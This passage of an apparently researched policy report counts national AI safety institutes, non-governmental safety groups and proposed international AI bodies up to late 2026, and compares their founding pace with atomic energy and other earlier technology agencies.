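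### New and repurposed institutions

The Centre for Future Generations finished its survey a few weeks earlier, in September 2024. It described the British, American and Japanese institutes as built from the ground up, and those of the EU and Singapore as extensions of existing institutions. It left out five members of the network (Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea) because they had not announced enough detail. It therefore counted six jurisdictions, one fewer than Araujo and colleagues.

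The three institutes in the first wave are also the three built from the ground up. That phrase overstates how new the American and Japanese institutes were, since both sit inside older agencies. In each case, the new part was a team with its own head and task.

The Centre suggests that new institutions move faster, and its main evidence is the British institute's early hiring and publications. Singapore is a counterexample. Its institute grew out of a 2019 governance model and had already red-teamed a frontier model when the EU AI Office was still looking for a head of its safety unit. With only six cases, it is also impossible to separate the effect of being new from the effect of money. The British institute was new, but it also had by far the largest budget and a prime minister who wanted results before his own summit. Some AI companies told the Centre that they worked with the British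 institute because its work was the best, not because it had come first.

### Six countries outside the G7

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre opened in June 2022 with a S$50 million grant, and the government designated it the country's AI safety institute in May 2024. Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had come to resemble the first-wave institutes in more than name.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Australia announced an institute within its industry department in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026.

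Iyer reports that India was still consulting the public about an institute in October 2024. In January 2025 its technology minister announced one, a central hub that works through universities and other partners. It is hard to classify because it is a named institute with government backing but resembles a research programme more than a testing team.

Kenya belongs to the International Network without having an institute, so counting the network's members is not a reliable way to count institutes. In August 2025 Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, and proposed founding one for the continent. They also found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states for which they had data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

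China has several candidates, but none fits well. Araujo and colleagues left out the Chinese AI Safety Network, which brought together existing organisations in 2024, because the government seemed to have little to do with it. They also doubted whether the network had contributed to the projects on its English-only website. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, also from 2024, is closer in name and publishes safety tests, but it is not a national body. The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in 2025. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), drawing on work by the Carnegie Endowment, describes it as a coalition of Chinese institutions that represents the country abroad and advises the government. It has a credible claim to official support but almost no budget and no staff of its own.

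| Country | Date and form | New public organisation? | Public body named to test advanced AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Existing centre, designated May 2024 | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Opened November 2024 in a state-funded research institute | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, in the industry department | Yes | Yes |
| India | Announced January 2025, hub with partner institutions | Doubtful | Doubtful |
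| Kenya | No institute | No | No |
| China | Network and Beijing institute (2024), association (2025) | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Adding the seven G7 members gives thirteen countries, and the number with an institute varies considerably with the definition. Six have founded new organisations: Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia. France and Germany are not among them because they linked existing agencies. Counting any body the state has named to test advanced models adds France, Germany and Singapore, for a total of nine. Including the doubtful cases of India and China brings the total to eleven. All three totals treat an announcement as a founding, which affects whether Australia counts.

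Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, use three groups instead of a single total: working institutes, announced ones, and network members without an institute, such as Kenya. The scheme is sensible, but counting plans can mislead. Soon after the Paris summit of February 2025, the article listed Germany in an emerging second wave of institutes, more than a year before the German government decided to found one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in February 2025, compares seven jurisdictions. It gives five a tick for having an AI governance institute and two a qualified mark, which it uses for unclear cases.

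Speed is easier to judge from a narrower group, the ten countries that signed the Seoul statement on the network in May 2024 (listed by Araujo and colleagues). By then, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had an institute or had decided on one. Of the other five, South Korea opened its institute after six months, France announced INESIA after eight, Australia announced its institute after 18, and Germany decided on one after about 25. After 30 months, Italy is the only signatory that has neither an institute nor a decision to create one.

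All five had publicly backed the idea by the same date, which makes them a good reference class for Italy but a poor one for countries that never signed. Two of the governments acted within eight months, while the others took far longer or didn't act at all. That is roughly what one would expect if keen governments go first, though five cases are too few to establish it.

### Surveys that count powers and capabilities

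Two comparisons from 2026 avoid the problem of definition by counting something other than institutes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 40 per cent of the countries, so nine at most, had what it calls relatively stable arrangements for red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits. Nearly half had them for safety research and risk modelling, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents.

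Unlike counting institutes, that approach gives a country no credit for a name alone. But the grades depend on the judgement of the writing group, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which co-led the work, is itself one of the borderline cases in the table above. The conference also warns that its sample is not a ranking and supports no conclusions about other countries. The results are better evidence that testing capacity is scarce than of which countries have it.

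*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models. It finds that four in five of the bodies that help govern general-purpose AI have mandates older than the technology. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI can act on what they find. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample places a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

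The usual response to general-purpose AI has been to assign the work to an existing organisation. This makes Italy more likely to give its cybersecurity agency, ACN, a new task than to found a new organisation.

The study's method is also worth copying. Its researchers recorded the confirmed absence of a rule or body as a finding, just as they recorded those that exist. Lists of institutes rarely do this, so readers usually can't tell whether a country missing from the list has no institute or wasn't checked.

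### Non-governmental organisations

There are far more non-governmental groups than public institutes. The most detailed count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), posted on the forums where many people in the field discuss their work. McAleese searched for groups using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites. He recorded each group's founding year and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents. Technical groups study AI systems and how to make them safe, while non-technical groups work on policy, governance and advocacy.

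He found 70 technical groups, of which 67 were still active in 2025, and 45 non-technical ones, or 49 in a revised version. Together they employed about 1,100 people, up from his estimate of 400 for 2022. The number of active technical groups fits a curve that grows by 24 per cent a year, doubling roughly every three years and three months. The number of non-technical groups fitted a straight line well in the first version, but the revised version gives growth of about 30 per cent a year. A handful of added groups seems to have caused this difference, so neither description is strong evidence of the growth pattern.

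The founding years are more useful here than the curves. With one duplicate removed, the list has 48 technical groups founded from 2021 to 2024, an average of twelve a year, and only 14 from the previous eleven years. By comparison, G7 governments founded six institutes between November 2023 and the end of 2026.

Several features of the list make these numbers softer than they look:

- It mixes charities with companies, university research groups and two individuals who each count as an organisation.
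- It is not purely non-governmental. The British institute appears among both the technical and the non-technical groups, and US CAISI and the EU AI Office among the latter.
- Six names, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are in both halves, so adding the halves together counts them twice.
- It leaves out safety researchers who work elsewhere. A commenter from a university group made this point, and McAleese agreed that he had measured the staff of AI safety organisations as a stand-in for the size of the field.

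McAleese says he applied each group's present staff number to all its earlier years, so a group with ten people today counts as having had ten in 2015, even if it began with two. This overstates past staff numbers, so the estimated staff growth of 21 per cent a year is probably too low. He also compared his 2022 model's prediction of 484 technical staff for 2025 with his new estimate of 620 and found an error of 22 per cent. This is a limited test of the model, because he produced both numbers and the new estimate rests on a longer list of groups.

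McAleese does not break the groups down by country. At least ten of the 115 entries in the first version are outside the G7, mainly in Beijing, Prague and Switzerland, which would put the G7's share at about nine in ten. The true share is probably lower, because searches in English tend to miss Chinese groups. The same commenter noted that many of these were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names.

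LawZero, a typical recent case from a G7 country, is a non-profit that designs safer AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, founded it in Montreal in 2025, and McAleese lists it with ten staff. It counts as a new Canadian organisation but not as a national institute. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of independent testing groups, including METR and Transluce, which are both already on McAleese's list. It is fair to include the Forum in a count of organisations, but it adds few testers. Because its members are not governments, it could not be the new international organisation with at least three G7 members that forecasters have in mind.

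In the spring of 2026, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to do a larger count, which meant finding every organisation in the field and estimating its staff and spending. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later in the year, and wrote up personal impressions in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. The notes are informal but explain well why such counts go wrong. One man held senior positions at four organisations because he had helped to fund them. One charity manages research expenses for 26 groups and also supports work on risks unrelated to AI. A scholarship scheme devotes perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of its effort to AI, and it is unclear what fraction of an organisation it should count as. The contractor also found many websites with a mission statement, a contact address and no sign of activity since.

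Public directories are compiled less carefully. The *Map of AI Safety v2* has categories for blogs, newsletters and podcasts alongside research and governance, so its total includes entries that are not organisations. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* lists 117 organisations in 16 countries, including a French company whose safety mission the compilers could not confirm from strong sources. It marks all 117 as active, which suggests that groups disappear from the list when they close.

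That omission distorts any founding rate. Suppose people start ten groups every year for ten years, and a tenth of the existing groups close each year. A directory of survivors would then list ten groups from the last year but only about four from the first (10 × 0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 3.9). A reader would conclude that foundings had more than doubled when they had not changed.

McAleese does better, because he keeps closed groups on the list with the year they ended. But he lists only three closures among the technical groups, over roughly 280 years of combined existence. That is about one per cent a year, which is hard to believe for small groups that depend on grants. One of the three, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had given up its technical research but not closed, and it appears among the non-technical groups as an advocacy organisation. Some of the growth in his curve must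 therefore come from the omission of older groups that disappeared before anyone recorded them.

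## Official records: international AI bodies with G7 members

Governments have mostly been slower to found international AI bodies than national institutes. The exception is the International Network, which went from a signed statement to a first meeting in six months, about as fast as Britain and Canada founded their institutes.

| Body | Proposal | Agreement | First meeting | G7 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
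| Global Partnership on AI | June 2018 | June 2020 | December 2020 | All seven |
| International Network | May 2024 | May 2024 | November 2024 | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | September 2024 | August 2025 | July 2026 | All seven, as UN members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | July 2026 | None reported | None known |

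The Network was easier to start than the others. It mostly linked existing government teams, so it did not need a treaty or a large secretariat.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France proposed an international study group on AI in June 2018, just before Canada hosted that year's G7 summit. In December the Canadian government published a mandate for the group, then named the International Panel on AI. The panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. The group opened as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

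The United States was the last G7 country to agree to join the Global Partnership on AI. Its officials worried that the partnership would burden companies with rules and duplicate work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In May 2020 the first Trump administration changed its mind, arguing that democracies had to counter China's approach to AI. Fourteen countries and the EU launched the partnership on 15 June 2020, and it held its first full meeting that December.

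GPAI had a small secretariat at the OECD and two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris. Its expert groups worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercial innovation, but did not test models. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's AI programme, and the combined group is now called GPAI.

The merger was closer to a closure than a founding and should not count as one, because a separate organisation became part of an older one after only four years. The 2020 launch does count, and it shows that all seven G7 governments can agree on a new AI body within two years of a proposal. But that body was a forum for experts with a very broad subject, which is easier to accept than a body that inspects AI models.

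### The International Network

All seven G7 governments signed the Seoul Statement of Intent on 21 May 2024. The signatories promised to work towards a network of institutes that would share research and make their tests comparable. The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but had no institute to send. (Kenya had none either, so that was not a strict condition.)

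By the time of the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see whether their results matched. Separate testers often get different results, because small differences in how they word a task or score an answer can change the outcome. Later joint exercises included tests of AI agents.

In December 2025 the Network's members adopted its present name, which leaves out "safety", and Britain became the coordinator. The Network still had ten members in July 2026.

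It is harder to say whether the Network is an organisation. It has members, a purpose and regular meetings, but the national institutes do the work, and a strict reader would call the Network a standing arrangement between them. Whether it counts greatly affects the base rate, because it is the only existing body that focuses on AI safety and has at least three G7 governments as members.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

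UN member states committed to a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It presented its first report at the Dialogue's opening session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

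The panel summarises evidence. According to Tanner and colleagues, it makes no policy recommendations because the co-chairs think these would politicise its work. The Dialogue is a meeting of all 193 member states with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its four themes included "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", AI's opportunities, and the gap between countries with and without access to it.

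Neither the panel nor the Dialogue is sure to continue. The panel has a three-year remit, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report a discussion in which some participants thought the Geneva meeting had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract and could not see where it was leading.

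During the Geneva preparations, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. If the governments' priorities decide the agenda, a UN organisation for AI could easily turn out not to be an AI safety organisation.

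### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. At the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. There is no sign that any G7 government was among them.

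China took a year to get from a speech to a signed founding agreement, half the time GPAI took to launch. The signatories may still have to ratify the agreement, so the organisation could take some time to open. Chinese officials expect to put its headquarters in Shanghai and present the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Its purpose and membership make it different from the kind of body forecasters have in mind, but it does show that a government willing to host can move fast when it doesn't wait for its rivals.

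The AI for Good Global Commission started even faster, meeting six days after the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched it on 2 July 2026 with the president of Rwanda and the head of Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Tanner and colleagues name the leaders of eight countries as members, all from outside the G7.

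### The G7 at Évian

The first 2026 proposals for a new body came from AI companies. French President Emmanuel Macron invited AI executives to a working lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian in June, which no host had done before. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI at the closed meeting. Canada supported the idea. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) also names the head of OpenAI as a proposer.

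The leaders took no binding decision on it. They adopted nine declarations, and the main commitments on AI covered age-appropriate systems for children and joint measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also discussed AI supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* also mentions a scheme for "trusted partners".

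In June 2026, the G7 leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own AI arrangement, although digital ministers had updated its reporting framework only weeks earlier. Japan started the process during its 2023 presidency, and companies report voluntarily under it on how they manage risks. The leaders had also not adopted a proposal for a new coalition.

### September 2026: a board and an institution

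Three months later several leaders were asking for an international body themselves. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how informally this began. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, about a joint appeal, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI rules with Macron on the French islands off Newfoundland, and France was pressing the UN Security Council to take up the subject, which it did on 23 September.

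Carney's own proposal is more specific. In mid-September he suggested a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their work. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release. Solomon had raised AI safety with other G20 countries a few days earlier. CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) has a stronger headline than his reported words justify, because he did not say that any of his G7 counterparts had agreed. No G7 government besides Canada's is known to have endorsed the board.

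Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

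These are considerable powers, and verification in particular goes beyond anything the International Network does. But the leaders only asked others to explore the idea, and they set no date, offered no money and named no host. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes the aim as a UN-backed body. That reading is plausible, but the leaders addressed UN members without saying that the institution should belong to the UN.

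At launch 22 leaders had signed, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **G7:** Canada and Germany
- **Other European countries:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both its president and its prime minister), Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

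Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline, which is surprising given how active Macron was that month. Only two signatories were G7 members, so an institution made up of these countries alone would have had one fewer than the three G7 members that forecasters require.

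Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the leaders' appeal but called for practical solutions. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors took the next practical step, which did not involve a new organisation. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that they met in Bangkok on 15 October and agreed to rehearse together how they would respond to AI risks in the financial system. They did not announce a date for the exercise.

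### The Paris Call of 9 November

Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of whom attended by video. It ended in a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next morning, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states, four of them in the G7.

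The Canadian list includes ten companies that signed alongside governments, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch list has nine, omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google, Meta and China did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

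The wording is firmer than in September. The signatories "commit today to establishing a structured framework for cooperation", which a hurried reader could take for the founding of an organisation. The details are more modest:

| Subject | What the signatories wrote | Does it create a body? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing models and managing risks, building on existing ones | No |
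| Results | Publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a shared public repository | No, though someone would have to run the repository |
| Company duties | Disclosure of known risks, and means to shut models down, including during training | No |
| Incidents | Faster alerts, building on existing arrangements | No |
| Future cooperation | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be" | Not yet, and perhaps never |

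Only the last of these could lead to a new body, and it concerns incident reports. A mechanism of that kind could be as simple as a list of contact officers. The signatories point to the International Network for evaluation, which suggests they would rather expand the work of an existing group than create another.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, and the Dutch version both list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. Verification means checking that others keep their promises, and governments sometimes create international inspectorates to do it. The call does not specify who would check whom, so this one-word difference supports few conclusions.

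Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, has complained that the Call is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, and developers promise to support outside evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate". However, their promise of shutdown mechanisms is more concrete than most of what governments have obtained at summits, and it also covers internal use of their models.

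The G7 countries have lined up differently each time:

| Country | Seoul Statement, May 2024 | Network's first meeting, November 2024 | September Call, 2026 (at launch) | Paris Call, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Italy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
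| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Canada is the only G7 member that joined all four. Five of the seven signed at least one of the 2026 texts, so it is not hard to find three G7 governments that favour international cooperation on AI safety. It is harder to get them to agree that this cooperation needs an organisation, and they have not done so yet.

### Britain's G20 presidency

The next opportunity is Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Its members include all seven G7 countries and China. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency. According to B.T.'s report of the speech, *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), he wants agreement on common global principles and standards that secure transparency and access. He repeated the plan on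 a call with Macron in November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact, and it included human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that British ministers want this agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law at home. Because members of parliament are already pressing for tighter domestic oversight, this order gives ministers a strong reason to finish the agreement.

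However, a compact is a written agreement, and none of these accounts mentions a new organisation. One could follow, since a government that has promised independent safety checks may want a joint body to organise them. It could equally leave them to national institutes and private testers.

The diplomacy will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements within Britain and a very tight timetable. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline would be the natural fallback if the G20 cannot agree. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on global guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China.

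A new organisation with three G7 members is probably more likely to come from a coalition of willing countries than from the G20. The G20 normally decides by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. Canada, France, Japan and Britain could set up an organisation without anyone else's permission.

### The American position

The White House opposes global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to bring AI under central control. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN scientific panel. An adviser represented the country at the Geneva Dialogue and spoke about adoption and economic growth.

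Støre told Zeff and colleagues that, in the President's view, only beating China matters. Støre is an interested party, and the record is more mixed. The United States helped to found the International Network, hosted its first meeting and has stayed in it under Trump. Bessent's presence on Macron's call suggests that someone in Washington wanted to hear what the others were planning.

The administration does not object to all new international groups. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, with a nonbinding declaration. Japan and Britain were among the first to sign. Germany and nine others joined at a meeting in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on the economic opportunities of AI. The administration seems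 willing to create groups that it leads and that focus on growth or supply, but not groups whose members might put limits on American companies.

The coalition that the AI executives proposed at Évian would fit that preference better than a UN institution, because it would be American-led. GPAI is the only precedent for the United States changing its mind. The United States resisted the Canadian and French plan for well over a year, then joined because of China. The same argument could be made now that China has 29 signatures for its own organisation. But this is only one case, and GPAI required very little of its members.

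### Arguments for and against a new body

The best reason for a new body is that it is easier to use a model across borders than to supervise it across them. The Paris signatories state that no country, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. A national institute depends on the goodwill of developers that are often based abroad, as Britain found when the US government interrupted its access to new models. A joint body could give every member access to the same results. It might also be harder for one government to cut off, depending on where the developers were.

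The speed of AI development adds to the case. In a letter to Burnham, which Byrne reproduces in part, the AI Security Institute warns that companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this makes development faster. If something goes badly wrong, ministers will want to have already agreed how to call an emergency meeting. The September Call includes a procedure for this, which no existing body has.

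However, existing bodies already do several of the proposed tasks. The International Network compares test methods, the UN panel reviews the science, and the Hiroshima process collects reports from companies. A new organisation would compete with them for the same few experts, whom national institutes already struggle to pay enough. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report generally wanted more independent evaluation beyond the safety institutes and better data on how people use AI in practice, and a new intergovernmental body is not the obvious way to get either.

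The objection about who would stay outside is harder to answer. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A body without either country would cover roughly a tenth of that computing power. Its members could still exchange warnings, test models that companies chose to submit, and make access to their markets conditional on testing, but they could not verify what happens inside the leading laboratories.

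Supporters can reply that waiting for both powers means waiting indefinitely, and that a smaller group can admit others later, as GPAI did. That seems right for a body that pools expertise, but it is much less convincing for one meant to verify compliance, because a country gains little safety by accepting the burden of inspections if its main competitor does not. Membership size also affects a body's purpose. A worldwide organisation might include China and several developing countries but focus mostly on capacity-building, as the Geneva submissions suggest, while a G7 group could concentrate on safety but would leave China out.

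There is little time to set up any of these designs before 2029. Counting from Carney's proposal in September 2026, a body that moved at GPAI's pace would launch in September 2028 and hold its first full meeting in March 2029. Whether it was founded before 2029 could therefore depend on which event counts as the founding. At the International Network's pace, the members could meet in spring 2027.

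### The bodies and proposals on four points

The four points below are whether a body is a new organisation, whether governments belong to it, whether AI safety is its main purpose, and whether at least three G7 countries are members. "New" refers to when governments created the body, or would create it. The International Network comes closest to meeting all four, but it dates from 2024, so it cannot be the next such organisation. Among the proposals, Canada's technology stability board would qualify most clearly if two other G7 governments joined. The coalition from Évian might also qualify if its rules were mainly about safety rather than trade and standards.

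| Body or proposal | New organisation? | International? | Focused on AI safety? | At least three G7 members? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | Yes, but part of the OECD's work since 2024 | Yes | No | Yes, seven |
| Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | No, a voluntary process | Yes | Partly | Yes, seven |
| International Network (2024) | Doubtful, links national bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes, five |
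| UN scientific panel (2025) | Yes | Partly, its members are experts and not states | Partly | No state members |
| UN Global Dialogue (2025) | No, a series of meetings | Yes | Partly | Yes, seven |
| Pax Silica (2025) | Doubtful, rests on a declaration | Yes | No | Yes, at least four |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (signed 2026) | Yes, once it opens | Yes | No | None known |
| AI for Good Global Commission (2026) | Doubtful, created through a UN agency | Yes, with company executives | No | None known |
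| US-led coalition (proposed June 2026) | Would be | Would be | Unclear | Only Canada known to be in favour |
| Technology stability board (proposed September 2026) | Would be | Would be | Yes | Only Canada so far |
| Institution in the September Call (2026) | Would be, if states build a separate one | Would be | Yes | Two supporters at launch |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No, a declaration | Yes | Yes | Four signatories |
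| Manchester Compact (planned for 2027) | No, a text | Would be | Yes | All seven are in the G20, but none besides Britain has committed itself |

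## Case histories: national bodies founded for earlier technologies

G7 governments have founded AI safety institutes much faster than they founded comparable bodies for earlier technologies. Four G7 countries had an AI safety institute about a year after the first was founded, and six had one after a little over two and a half years. Atomic energy commissions spread fastest among the older bodies, but it took seven years for four countries to have one and ten years for six.

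| | Atomic energy body | Data protection authority | Parliamentary technology assessment office | Cybersecurity agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First founding | France, October 1945 | Germany, January 1977 | United States, October 1972 | Germany, January 1991 |
| Canada | 1946 | 1977 | None | 2018 |
| France | 1945 | 1978 | 1983 | 2009 |
| Germany | 1956 | 1977 | 1990 | 1991 |
| Italy | 1952 | 1997 | 1997 (a committee) | 2021 |
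| Japan | 1956 | 2016 | None | 2005 |
| United Kingdom | 1954 | 1984 | 1989 | 2016 |
| United States | 1946 | None | 1972, closed 1995 | 2018 |
| Years until the fourth country | 7 | 7 | 18 | 26 |
| Years until the sixth country | 10 | 39 | Not reached | 28 |
| Founding rate per year | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The dates are those of founding laws, decrees or official openings. Using another founding stage would move most of them by a year or less. For the founding rate, waiting time for the other six countries starts when the first country founds its body, and it runs until December 2026 for countries that never followed.

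### Atomic energy, the fast case

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Within 14 months, France, the United States and Canada each had a national atomic energy body.

General de Gaulle received the draft ordinance founding the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) on 14 October, and his government approved it four days later, according to the commission's exhibition text *Pioniere von gestern Wegbereiter von morgen*. Grammatico-Vidal (2009), in *Changes in the Legal Status of the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA)*, calls the ordinance the commission's birth certificate. French physicists had begun secret work on a nuclear weapon in 1939 but had no part in the American bomb project. According to Bercegol's *The technological priorities of French nuclear power*, the new commission was meant to give France a place in atomic research.

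The bomb was probably not the only reason for that speed. *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique* (Coutrot, 1981) contrasts the decision with the slow compromises typical of modernisation in a normally working democracy. De Gaulle led a provisional government, and France did not elect its first post-war assembly until three days after the ordinance. Canada, which needed its parliament's approval, took longer. Work on a control board began there on 20 September 1945, and the founding Act came into force on 12 October 1946, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Regulation*. The US Congress took most of a year, largely because it could not agree whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge.

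Britain's founding date is the hardest to determine. The *Atomic Energy Act 1946* gave responsibility for atomic energy to the Minister of Supply, and a separate Atomic Energy Authority followed only in July 1954. The Authority inherited nearly 20,000 employees, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years*, so British atomic work clearly began before 1954. The National Archives' *Records of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority and its predecessors* goes back to a wartime directorate code-named Tube Alloys.

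The choice of date changes the comparison with AI. If giving the job to a ministry counts as a founding, Britain was the fourth country, in November 1946, and the wait for the fourth country falls from seven years to 13 months. That is almost exactly the pace of the AI institutes, most of which are also units of ministries or agencies. Foundings may therefore seem faster now only because governments are creating smaller bodies and analysts are counting them.

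The other three countries came later, Germany and Japan because they could not have acted sooner. Allied restrictions in Germany lasted until 1955. *History*, by Germany's advisory Commission on Radiological Protection, dates the atomic ministry to October of that year and the German Atomic Commission to 26 January 1956. Japan was under occupation until April 1952. Its parliament passed a basic law on atomic energy in December 1955, and its Atomic Energy Commission started on 1 January 1956 (Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The mission*). Excluding the years when these two countries could not have acted raises the founding rate from 0.16 to 0.28.

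Italy had more freedom but did not set up a nuclear energy committee until 1952. *Nuclear energy and science policy in post-war Italy* describes the long negotiations between industry, universities and politicians that led to this special committee of the national research council. The committee became a separate national body in 1960, according to *History and regulatory references*, a history by its successor, ENEA.

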